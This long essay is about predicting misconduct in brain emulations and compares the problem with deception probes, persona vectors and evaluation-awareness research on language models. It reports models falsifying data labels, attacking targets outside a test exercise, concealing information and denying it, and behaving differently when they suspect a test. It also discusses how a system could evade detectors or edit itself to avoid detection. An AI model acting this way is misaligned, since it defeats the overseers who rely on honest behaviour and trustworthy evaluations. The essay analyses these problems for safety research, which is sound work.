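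Something like this happened on a small scale in Tajikistan. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, had to estimate a new weight for time spent in prison. They suggest that a mass amnesty, which released most prisoners early, may have changed what a long stay in prison indicated. The other weights carried over, even to a much poorer country with a different legal system.

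Fazel and colleagues cite a field study in which the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised had an AUC of only 0.55 for predicting reoffending among released prisoners, compared with around 0.70 in mostly small research studies. Several brain studies used scores on that checklist as their outcome, but even a brain measure that predicted the score perfectly would have predicted these men's reoffending only slightly better than chance.

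Apart from age and sex, the 14 facts OxRec uses concern people's criminal histories, social circumstances, addictions and mental health, so its success is also not direct evidence about biological markers. Many of these facts, such as neighbourhood poverty, would have no clear meaning for an emulation.

### A setting outside the range of the evidence

Moving from a human setting to an emulation's would be a much bigger change than moving from Sweden to Tajikistan. Suppose that every human setting in the literature lies between 0 and 0.2 on the scale of E, and that the emulation's setting is at 1. With the same b and d as before, the marker's slope would be 0.20 at one end of the human range and 0.14 at the other. If these slopes are correlations, researchers would need about 4,100 people in each setting for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most marker studies are far smaller,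 so they could report that the marker works equally well in every human setting, even though its slope would be negative in the emulation.

OxRec therefore supports only the conclusion that rankings often hold when the conduct is familiar, the people live under recognisable laws and the predictors keep their meaning. A donor's honesty may help predict whether an emulation would cheat a colleague for money, but not whether it would secretly copy itself to escape deletion, because nobody in the human studies faced that choice.

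If about ten years of social change in Chicago could make a model overpredict arrests by 89 per cent, probabilities estimated from living people should not be applied to emulations. However, the size and direction of the error for emulations cannot be inferred from the Chicago results. Misconduct might be much rarer among emulations, because their operators can watch them closely, or much more common, because emulations have more to fear and more power. Complete logs might also make some of their misconduct easier to record than human crime, which would remove one source of error that affected the Chicago study.

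Recalibration could correct the probabilities only after emulations had begun to misbehave. The English study followed guidelines that call for at least 100 violent reoffences in this kind of test. If 1 per cent of donors' emulations did something seriously harmful, researchers would need emulations of about 10,000 donors to observe 100 independent cases, and copies of the same donor would be a poor substitute.

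Until then, the clinician can at least look for parts of the donor's life that resembled his emulation's new position. His clean criminal record mainly shows that he was not caught committing ordinary crimes in ordinary circumstances. If he once controlled a budget that nobody audited, or managed people who could not easily complain, accounts of his behavior from people who worked with him then would be more informative than that record.

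## Looking for better predictors in the complete state of an emulation

Engineers with full access to the state of the donor's emulation could examine what produces its conduct, whereas people who worked with the donor can describe only what he did. The engineers could read every variable without a brain scanner's measurement error, including variables that no scanner can detect, and could change a variable and observe the effect. Removing measurement error would improve the existing markers only modestly, so a much better predictor would have to come from new variables.

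### A perfect reading of an old marker

Random measurement error weakens correlations. Psychologists describe the effect with the attenuation formula:

r(measured) = r(true) × √(R(marker) × R(outcome))

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. Suppose a brain-scan marker has a reliability of 0.4 and correlates 0.20 with recorded misconduct. If engineers could read the marker perfectly but the misconduct records stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.20/√0.4, or about 0.32. With equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders, the AUC would rise from about 0.61 to 0.68. The marker would still account for only 10 per cent of the variation in recorded misconduct.

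Some scans are this unreliable. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) measured the reliability of functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. It was 0.39 in a dataset with 6 minutes of scanning per person, 0.48 with 20 minutes and 0.79 with 60 minutes. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as participants' ages, but longer scans probably explain much of the improvement. Raising reliability from 0.39 to 0.79 would increase a correlation of 0.20 to about 0.28, so an hour in an ordinary scanner could provide most of the improvement that a perfect reading would. Cortical thickness already has a reliability above 0.96, so measuring it perfectly would barely change its correlation with anything.

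Better records of conduct would also improve the correlation in the example. If the measure of conduct had a reliability of 0.6, replacing it with a perfect record from complete logs would raise the correlation to 0.41. This would require the logs but not access to the emulation's brain.

Even a perfect reading captures an emulation at only one moment. Part of what looks like error in a scan is real day-to-day variation, as when a tired person responds more weakly to mistakes. Reading every neuron once would record the tiredness exactly, so engineers would still have to average readings from many occasions to measure the lasting trait.

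### Variables that no scanner can see

An fMRI scanner averages activity over cubes of tissue, usually 2 to 3 millimetres across, and even a 2-millimetre cube contains well over 100,000 cells. Suppose a cube contains two intermingled groups of neurons, one that promotes an angry reaction and one that restrains it. When somebody insults one donor, the first group fires 60 times a second and the second fires 40. In another donor, the rates are reversed. The total is 100 in both, so the scanner would give similar readings for two men who might react very differently. Access to the complete state of their emulations would let researchers measure each group separately, which they could not do with any amount of extra scanning.

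An emulation would also provide wiring and activity from the same individual. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine the two exceptionally rare, even for animals. With both, engineers could check whether weak activity in a region comes from weak inputs, the properties of its own neurons or strong inhibition. These causes might have different implications for conduct.

The complete state of an emulation includes only what its engineers modeled, so a chemical they left out, such as noradrenaline, could not serve as a predictor.

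### Changing a variable

Suppose a group of neurons is unusually active in emulations that cheat. The activity might cause the cheating, or it might reflect guilt about it. To find out, engineers could restore an emulation to its state just before it decided to cheat, halve the group's activity and see whether it still cheats.

Comparing one run in which the group's activity is halved with one unaltered run would prove little, because brains are probably chaotic and even an irrelevant change might alter a decision. Engineers would need many runs of each kind, and many with an equally large change elsewhere in the emulation. For example, if the emulation cheated in 30 per cent of 200 unaltered runs, 29 per cent of 200 runs with a change elsewhere and 12 per cent of 200 runs with the group's activity halved, that would be strong evidence that the group contributes to cheating in this emulation.

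That would not show that the group predicts which donors cheat. Switching off the part of the brain that controls the hands would stop nearly anyone from stealing, but that area may be the same in thieves and honest people. A useful predictor has to vary between donors as well as affect conduct. Such experiments are therefore best for checking a candidate predictor, while finding one usually requires comparing many individuals.

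### How engineers would learn a predictor

To learn a predictor from complete states, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose situations in which an antisocial disposition should matter, such as an insult or an unguarded sum of money, and put every donor's emulation through them.
2. Record the same variables at the same moments, such as the firing of each neuron in the half-second after the insult.
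3. Reduce the recordings to a small number of features that exist in every donor. These could be the average activity of each cell type in each region, or principal components, which are weighted combinations that capture the largest differences between donors.
4. Fit a weight to each feature so that the total score matches recorded conduct as closely as possible. The record could include conduct in test runs.
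5. Fix the weights and score the emulations of donors who played no part in any earlier step.

With features x and weights w, the score is:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The last step is easy to get wrong when there are copies. Suppose a company has ten donors with 1,000 copies each, and only the seventh donor's copies are dangerous. If engineers assign copies at random to the fitting and testing groups, a model can learn to identify the seventh donor's copies by some harmless peculiarity of his brain. It will then classify every copy in the testing group correctly, but nothing it has learned would help with an eleventh donor. Engineers must therefore put all copies of a donor in the same group, and extra copies add little to the number of independent cases.

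### Billions of variables and few donors

A linear model with at least 50 features can nearly always reproduce the outcomes of 50 donors exactly, even if those outcomes were random. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it was also a risk in the rearrest study of 45 men.

Searching for a single good predictor has the same problem. The table shows roughly how strong the best correlation would be if the variables were all unrelated to conduct and independent of each other.

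| Donors | Best of 1 million useless variables | Best of 86 billion useless variables |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

An engineer who searched roughly one variable for each neuron in a human brain, across 50 donors, should expect to find one that correlates about 0.8 with misconduct by chance. Real neurons do not vary independently, so the effective number of variables is smaller, but with a million effective variables the expected correlation would still be 0.63.

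Marek and colleagues used brain scans from about 50,000 living people to relate brain measurements to cognitive ability, mental health and other characteristics. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01 in size, and the strongest that replicated in new participants was 0.16. In a brain-imaging study of typical size, about 25 participants, chance alone can move a correlation up or down by as much as 0.52 (99 per cent confidence interval), so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same relation.

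Models that combined many measurements did better, but they overfitted. Their average correlation was 0.46 in the people used to fit them and 0.17 in new people, even in samples that reached nearly 2,000. Predictions generalized best when the researchers first reduced the measurements to relatively few features. They also worked better for cognitive ability than for mental health, which is discouraging for predicting antisocial conduct.

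Other researchers dispute how far this pessimism should go. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models combining many measurements may not need thousands of people. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, raised a problem with estimating replication rates by repeatedly resampling a dataset, but agreed that larger samples reliably help. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, reported that study design affects replicability as well as sample size.

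The number of donors needed for a search in emulations depends heavily on how strong the best predictor is. Suppose engineers test 86 billion variables, correct their significance threshold for that many tests, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real predictor. They would need about 2,500 donors if its correlation with conduct were 0.16, but only about 220 if it were 0.5. A search through complete states could therefore succeed with a few hundred donors, but only if those states contain a variable much more informative than anything researchers have found with scanners, and if engineers can identify the same variable in every donor.

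Even a few hundred wiring diagrams could be hard to get. According to *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila*, researchers will be able to compare the wiring diagrams of relatively few fly brains for the foreseeable future. The paper's project imaged more than 6,000 fly brains, but with ordinary light microscopes, which can't trace every connection.

Engineers with the donor's file could avoid the shortage by studying only his emulation, rather than comparing him with other people. They could run it thousands of times to learn what its brain does shortly before it loses its temper. That would give them a warning signal for this emulation, even if the same signal didn't predict an outburst in any other. But they could find the signal only if the emulation sometimes lost its temper while they were recording.

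### Individual differences in flies

The best evidence that fine details of a brain can predict individual behaviour comes from fruit flies. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) mentions several cases. The clearest involves a few dozen neurons that carry visual signals between the two sides of the brain. Chance events during development wire these neurons differently on the left and right, and the difference is larger in some flies than in others.

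Researchers let each fly walk back and forth between two black stripes that it could not reach. Some flies walked almost straight and others wandered, and how much a fly wandered on one day correlated about 0.75 with how much it wandered on another. The researchers then imaged the brains of 103 flies. Flies with more asymmetric wiring had walked straighter, with a correlation of −0.67 between asymmetry and wandering. The researchers had compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 of anatomy, or 1,332 pairs, but a correlation this strong in 103 animals would be very unlikely to arise by chance even among that many comparisons.

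They also tested whether the neurons caused the difference. The correlation disappeared in flies whose neurons they had silenced. Depriving flies of sight in one eye, which artificially makes visual processing lopsided, made them walk straighter.

Churgin and colleagues gave genetically identical flies a choice between two unpleasant smells, then recorded activity in five of the roughly 50 clusters of connections where the fly's brain first processes smell. A model fitted to 47 flies accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in their preferences, and for 31 per cent when tested on 22 other flies. The improvement is probably luck, since with 22 flies the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 63 per cent. Most of the useful information was in the difference in activity between two clusters, which an instrument that averaged them would have missed.

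To check whether the recordings reflected what a fly had just smelled, the researchers exposed other flies to the same sequences of smells without giving them a choice. The model could not predict those flies' experiences from their brain activity.

This experiment is also a real example of attenuation. Across all 69 flies, the model accounted for 20 per cent of the variation. Churgin and colleagues estimate that it would have accounted for 46 per cent if neither the recordings nor the behaviour had varied from one measurement to the next, but the 90 per cent interval around that estimate runs from 6 to 90 per cent. Perfect measurement might therefore improve prediction greatly or hardly at all.

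A second predictor did worse on new animals. The density of a protein found at synapses accounted for 22 per cent of the variation among the 22 flies used for fitting, but only 8 per cent among 31 new flies, a result that was not statistically significant. Predictors also seemed to depend on the choice the flies faced. When flies chose between a smell and plain air, activity in the smell-sensing neurons accounted for 23 per cent of the variation, but this fell to 8 per cent when the researchers left out one unusual fly.

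These studies succeeded with few animals because the researchers examined a small circuit whose function was already known, and could find its parts in every fly. Nobody knows as precisely which human neurons make a person exploit others.

### Reading deception in language models

Researchers can already read and alter every variable in an artificial neural network. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. A linear probe turns these activations, h, into one score:

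score = w · h + b

Researchers build a probe for deception by collecting activations from honest and dishonest answers, then fitting w and b so that dishonest answers score higher. Steps 2 to 5 in the search for an antisocial disposition would work in much the same way.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that linear probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After correction, the probes caught 73.2 per cent. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7 per cent of the answers flagged by such a probe would be lies, because honest answers would far outnumber deceptive ones.

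The more serious problem appeared when Cooney and colleagues changed the origin of the lies. They first tested four detectors on models that were instructed or otherwise prompted to lie, then trained 13 models to hide something without any such prompt. One of these models, for example, used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French and wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, but denied knowing this when asked.

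Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that did not use the model's written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained-in lies. Another language model, given the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies, but partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the concealed information. An emulation would not automatically produce such a transcript.

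This result suggests a problem with the easiest way to collect examples of dishonesty for a predictor, which is to ask emulations to lie or cheat. A predictor fitted to those examples might detect the emulation of an honest donor who is only following instructions and miss that of a dishonest donor who has his own reasons to deceive.

### When a probe learns the wrong thing

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what eight existing probes were detecting. They asked three language models factual questions, once as ordinary assistants and once as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave them 8,916 answers. Most of the probes distinguished true from false answers quite well, but they could have done so merely by recognising the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore placed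 the true answers after the same instruction as well.

They also built a test in which true answers broke an instruction and false ones obeyed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct number appeared in round brackets and a wrong number in square ones. The table gives the AUC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

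| Examples used to build the probe | Different instructions for true and false answers | Same instruction for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up questions asking whether the model had lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
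| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows results for the researchers' own probe. Its training examples included some in which obedience required a false answer, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its success with the role-playing characters is better evidence, since none of its training examples involved them. von Klinski and colleagues still expect there are other misleading cues they haven't found. On a newer model, the probe based on follow-up questions scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for such cues, but its AUC was only 0.17 on role-play that used the same instruction for both answers.

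A predictor for emulations could make the same mistake. If every emulation that cheated during fitting did so because an experimenter had asked it to, the predictor might detect obedience. An emulation that cheated against its instructions would then look especially safe.

The choice of training examples also mattered a great deal in other recent work. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained on several styles of writing averaged an AUC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training, and attributed earlier failures to narrow training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a universal probe is the right aim. Their best single probe raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They made those choices after seeing the results,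 so the larger gain shows what might be possible rather than what an operator would get.

Success in a new subject can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly identified its lies about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template rather than the lying.

Probes do work well for some practical purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has used them to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models for cyberattacks, and that the best ones perform as well as language-model classifiers that need much more compute. Developers can collect or write many examples of such requests, but they have few or no examples of a capable system secretly pursuing a harmful aim, and they would have just as few of an emulation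 doing so.

On this evidence, Kumar is probably right that better examples would fix many failures. They might not fix the failure on trained-in lies, because nobody can collect examples of every motive in advance.

### Character traits as directions

A deception probe detects what a model is doing now. Persona vectors are closer to a measure of disposition. Chen and colleagues developed them in a 2025 project at the AI company Anthropic, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in an evil way and then in a harmless way. They keep the answers that clearly fit, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

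v = mean(h | evil) − mean(h | harmless)

For example, suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The persona vector would be the difference between these averages, (2, −1). A new state of (2, 1) would lie 60 per cent of the way from the harmless average to the evil one, measured along that vector.

Researchers can also add the vector to a model's activations to make it act more evil, or subtract it to suppress the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. They can therefore test directly whether a persona vector affects behaviour, which is an advantage over markers such as heart rate. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work that used the vectors to predict and control changes in a model's personality after training on a narrow task. In one well-known case, training a model to write insecure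 code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and the training appears to have moved it along the "evil" direction.

If brains had similar directions, engineers could check whether the donor's emulation had moved towards cruelty after each new job or promotion. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers could not extract every trait they looked for. It also leaves open whether a map of traits in one model carries over to others. The equivalent question for emulations is whether one donor's predictor would work on another donor.

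### Where the comparison with a brain fails

A probe fitted to one donor's neurons would be meaningless in another's, because two people's brains do not match neuron for neuron. Averaging over regions or cell types would make donors comparable, but would discard some of the detail that makes full state access valuable. Copies of a language model all have the same connections, so the 500th activation in a layer plays the same role in each copy. Flies are an intermediate case, because researchers can find the same clusters of connections in every individual.

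Language models also usually keep the same connection strengths while people use them, whereas a brain changes its synapses as it learns. If the emulation kept learning, the neurons a predictor relied on might take on different roles within days of the predictor being fitted, or within minutes if the emulation ran very fast.

Researchers can create thousands of examples of evil answers by giving a language model a one-line instruction. A gentle person who receives the same instruction will act cruel without becoming cruel, so the difference between their brain states with and without the instruction might mainly reflect acting. Comparing donors who really differ in cruelty would avoid this problem, but it would again require hundreds of donors.

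A lasting disposition might be easier to define in an emulation than in a language model, even if it is harder to find. A language model can take on many characters, which complicates the use of probes, and it is not always clear what it means to say that the model believes something. A person's beliefs and character are usually more stable across conversations.

Finally, having a simple direction for each trait may be a feature of language models rather than of minds in general. In the two fly studies, simple measures of a circuit did predict behaviour, but those studies concerned walking and smell. No one knows whether cruelty has a comparably simple basis in a human brain.

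### Choosing or editing emulations by their scores

If engineers overcame these problems and found a predictor that worked on new donors, operators would want to use it to choose donors or improve emulations. Either use could make its scores misleading.

If a company examines 100 candidate donors and keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk, that donor's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations below average. His expected true risk is below average by 2.5 standard deviations times the predictor's correlation with true risk. With a correlation of 0.46, the average in the people Marek and colleagues used for fitting, that is 1.15 standard deviations. With 0.17, the average in new people, it is only 0.43. The donor's expected risk is still lower than that of one chosen at random, but a company that relied on the first figure would expect nearly three times the real benefit.

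Editing is riskier than selection because it can break the link between the score and conduct. For example, if a predictor penalized a slow heart rate, engineers could improve the donor's score by speeding up his simulated heart from 52 to 70 beats a minute, without changing whatever in his brain had kept it slow. A predictor based on neurons could fail in the same way if those neurons were correlated with a disposition but didn't cause it.

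The problem remains when the predictor is partly right. If the direction that changes an emulation's score is at an angle θ to the direction that changes its real risk, and score and risk are measured in the same units, the smallest edit that lowers the score by a given amount lowers the real risk by only cos θ times as much. When cos θ is 0.2, an edit that lowers the score by 3 units lowers the real risk by 0.6. If engineers edited every emulation to the same low score, the predictor's AUC would fall to 0.5, although the emulations might still differ greatly in real risk.

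Language models provide some evidence that an imperfect direction can substantially change behaviour if it is added strongly enough. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors early in a model's training. These pointed in a rather different direction from the final vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but adding them to the finished model still made it act more evil.

The same experiment suggests why a good score after editing might not last. Later training on human preferences made the model express evil and flattery much less, but vectors taken from the model before that training could still bring those traits out, so the model had kept its capacity for them. An edited emulation might likewise seem gentle until stress or a new role pushed its brain activity back in the old direction.

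Automatic searches would make this worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible edits improve the score, but only 10 of those make the emulation gentler. The other 90 raise the score because of errors in the predictor. A program that picked one of the 100 at random would choose a real improvement one time in ten. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes both possibilities for language models. Cooney and colleagues did not train models against their detectors, so even their poor results on trained-in lies may overstate how well the detectors would work on a system under pressure to avoid detection. An emulation that feared deletion and could alter its own state would have a reason to alter it to avoid detection.

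Engineers could guard against this by holding back a second predictor, built from different features and different donors, until they had finished editing. If its score did not improve along with the first predictor's, they would have reason to distrust the edit. But this check would work only once or twice. If they kept revising the edit until both scores looked good, they would be fitting the emulation to the errors of both predictors, and only the emulation's later conduct could show whether it had become safer.

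## Testing an emulation by running copies of it

Engineers can test how an emulation behaves without waiting for it to harm somebody. They can save its state, run a copy in a situation where it could do harm, and record what the copy does. They can then restore the saved state, change the situation and try again.

Suppose a company wants the donor's emulation to manage a charity's money. Engineers save the emulation's state and start a copy in a virtual office, where a supplier offers it a bribe. They record the copy for one subjective day, then stop it. The next copy starts from the same saved state, so it has no memory of the offer. For this copy, the engineers might make the bribe larger, send the auditor on holiday, or have the supplier insult the emulation first. By changing one detail at a time, they can discover which detail makes it take the money. Psychologists can't do this with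 a living person, because he remembers the first offer when he gets the second.

Each run needs a different situation or different random numbers. Otherwise the copies will never diverge, and 3,000 runs will provide no more information than one.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose the emulation has a probability p of doing serious harm in each run. The chance that it does none in n independent runs is:

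(1 − p)ⁿ

If an emulation does harm in 0.1 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 runs is about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so engineers who see no harm in 3,000 runs can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, after n runs without harm, the upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n.

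| Runs without harm | Upper limit on harm per run | Harmful acts this still allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a company that plans to use the emulation ten million times can't rule out thousands of harmful acts from 3,000 runs without one.

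The company wants to know how this donor's emulation behaves, so each of the 3,000 runs counts as evidence. If the question were about other donors, the runs would together count as only one case.

### Situations outside the sample

The limit applies to real use only if the test situations resemble the real ones. Let r(z) be the rate of harm in situation z, Q(z) the share of test runs with that situation, and P(z) its share of real uses. Then:

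rate in tests = Σ Q(z) r(z)

rate in use = Σ P(z) r(z)

If the emulation is dangerous only in situations that are common in real life but absent from the tests, its rate of dangerous behavior can be zero in the tests and high in real life.

Tests of AI models show that a small change in the situation can greatly change behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra never falsified the labels. A tester who had used only the second set of instructions could have put the upper limit on the rate of falsification at 0.015 per cent. That would have been correct for those instructions, but the observed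 rate without the explanation was more than ten times higher, at 0.17 per cent.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger difference when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

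Repeating the same few situations is therefore a poor use of 3,000 runs. Suppose the emulation always cheats in 2 per cent of the situations it will meet and never in the others. If engineers try 30 situations 100 times each, they have a 55 per cent chance of never seeing it cheat. If they try 3,000 different situations once each, they will almost certainly see it cheat dozens of times.

Even varied tests can miss a rare trigger. For example, an emulation might do anything to protect the donor's daughter. If one use in 100,000 includes a threat to her, 3,000 randomly chosen test situations have only a 3 per cent chance of including such a threat, while ten million uses would include about 100. Engineers who think of this trigger can and should test it deliberately, but to calculate an overall rate they also have to estimate how often it occurs in real life. They can't deliberately test a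 trigger that nobody has thought of.

With full access to the emulation's state, engineers can study some rare events in fewer runs, using a method called splitting. Suppose the emulation would steal the charity's money only after looking for a password and then logging in at night, and each of these three steps has a 1 in 100 chance of happening once the previous one has. The overall chance of theft is one in a million, so engineers would need about ten million ordinary runs to see ten thefts. With splitting, they could do 1,000 runs, save the roughly ten copies that look for the password, and start 100 new runs from each. About ten of those copies would log in at night, and another 100 runs from each would produce about ten thefts, for a total of about 3,000 runs. The estimate would be rough, and engineers would have to know in advance which steps lead to a theft.

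### Small differences, slow harms and computing costs

A test run can't show what the emulation will do on a particular day. Computers usually store each quantity in a model with 52 binary digits of detail. At a hypothetical rate of one doubling every hundredth of a second, a difference in the last digit would become as large as the quantity itself in about half a second. A copy and the working emulation will therefore soon have different thoughts, even if engineers reproduce the working day almost perfectly. Test runs can still show how often the emulation takes a bribe, such as in 5 per cent of the situations tested.

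A company could save money by testing an emulation at coarse numerical settings and using fine ones for its real work, but it would then be testing a slightly different emulation from the one it used. Linssen and Koene say that some brain models store quantities with 8 bits or fewer to save computing power, and that halving the time between calculations typically doubles the amount of computation. They also warn that numerical accuracy can have a large effect on how a network behaves. The company could check whether the settings change the results by running a few hundred of the same tests at both.

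Some harms also take years to develop. An honest bookkeeper might begin to steal only after five years of boredom and resentment, so one-day runs would never reveal the stealing.

| 3,000 runs lasting | Total subjective time | Calendar time on one computer at 1,000 times human speed | Cost at 10 euros per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subjective day | 8 years | 3 days | 720,000 euros |
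| Five subjective years | 15,000 years | 15 years | 1.3 billion euros |

The speed and price are invented, and early emulations may be much slower. The Fudan University simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed, and at that rate 3,000 one-day runs would take the machine nearly 1,000 years.

A cheaper way to look for slow harms is to keep a few copies subjectively older than the rest. If ten copies did similar work but were always five subjective years ahead, a change in their conduct would warn the operator early. But even if all ten had clean records, the risk over those five years could still be as high as about 26 per cent, so this method could detect a common change but not a rare one.

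### What a marker would still add

Even if a committee could run all these tests, heart rates and brain scans would still be useful for choosing donors. The scan that produces an emulation destroys the donor's brain, so the committee has to choose donors before it can test their emulations. At that point, it has only their histories and the readings from their living bodies.

Those readings are easy to take but would not sort the candidates very well. If dangerous people's heart rates averaged 0.2 standard deviations lower than other people's, as in the pooled studies, rejecting the half of the candidates with the slowest heart rates would remove about 58 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 50 per cent if the committee rejected half at random. A better predictor, learned from internal states, could sort emulations after the scan and let the company run its long tests on the most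 promising ones.

Engineers could also use markers as a warning while an emulation is working, because they can monitor its brain activity continuously but can't stage a test before every decision. When a signal resembled the activity that came before harm in test runs, they could pause the emulation, save its state and run 100 copies forward for a subjective hour. If none did anything wrong, the emulation could resume without noticing the interruption. If 30 did, they would have a strong reason not to resume it. A marker with many false alarms could still be useful, since each false alarm would use only some computing time.

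Finally, some situations cannot be staged convincingly, such as an emulation governing a country of millions of real people for a century. For such roles, a marker that had predicted conduct across many smaller tests might be the best evidence available, though still weak.

### An emulation that suspects a test

Restoring a saved state removes the emulation's memory of earlier tests but not its ability to recognise that it is being tested. If an implausible detail makes it suspicious in the first run, the same detail will probably make it suspicious in the thousandth. The donor would also have known before his scan that companies test emulations, and every copy would remember this.

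A clean record can be much less informative if the emulation suspects that it is being tested. Suppose it realises this in 90 per cent of runs and then always behaves well. Only 300 of the 3,000 runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in such situations rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. If large temptations make it suspicious because they seem too good to be true, the tests may provide no evidence about how it would respond to a large temptation it believed was real.

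Current AI models often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones. However, most of the tests were short exchanges that often looked like quiz questions, which are easier to recognise than a carefully staged day at work. Models may also notice a test when asked about it that they would otherwise have missed, and the method assumes that they answer honestly.

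In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. OpenAI reports that Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because of this awareness and the short testing period. Suspecting a test could also make a subject behave worse than it would in real life. The AI Security Institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacked outside targets partly because it thought they were simulated. A gentle person may rob a bank in a video game, and an emulation might similarly steal from people it believed were fictional.

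A copy of an emulation may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity researchers can read. In every model, at least one layer distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did (correlations below 0.19). These low correlations are less surprising given that all the questions in this comparison came from one test and very few answers mentioned testing, which left little variation to predict. Anthropic also found that its model Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so. Engineers would therefore need to look for suspicion in an emulation's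 brain activity as well as in what it said.

The donor's emulation may be harder to deceive than a language model in some ways. It would see its colleagues' faces, hear their voices and remember how they normally behave, whereas a language model usually sees only text and perhaps images. If the emulation feared deletion, it would also have a strong reason to look for mistakes in the test. But language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, while the donor may never have seen a test of an emulation. People also get absorbed in their work and forget earlier doubts. And since the emulation would live in virtual surroundings anyway, a slightly artificial office would not show it that it was being tested.

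The best staged test of an emulation would begin with real events. OpenAI tested Astra this way, using 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to AI models. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had Astra continue from there, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. When a judge model was shown the original and Astra's continuation and had to pick the original, it picked Astra's 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from several models. Engineers could similarly save an emulation's state in the middle of an ordinary afternoon and stage only what happened next. The copy would have less reason to be suspicious because it would already have lived through a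 real morning.

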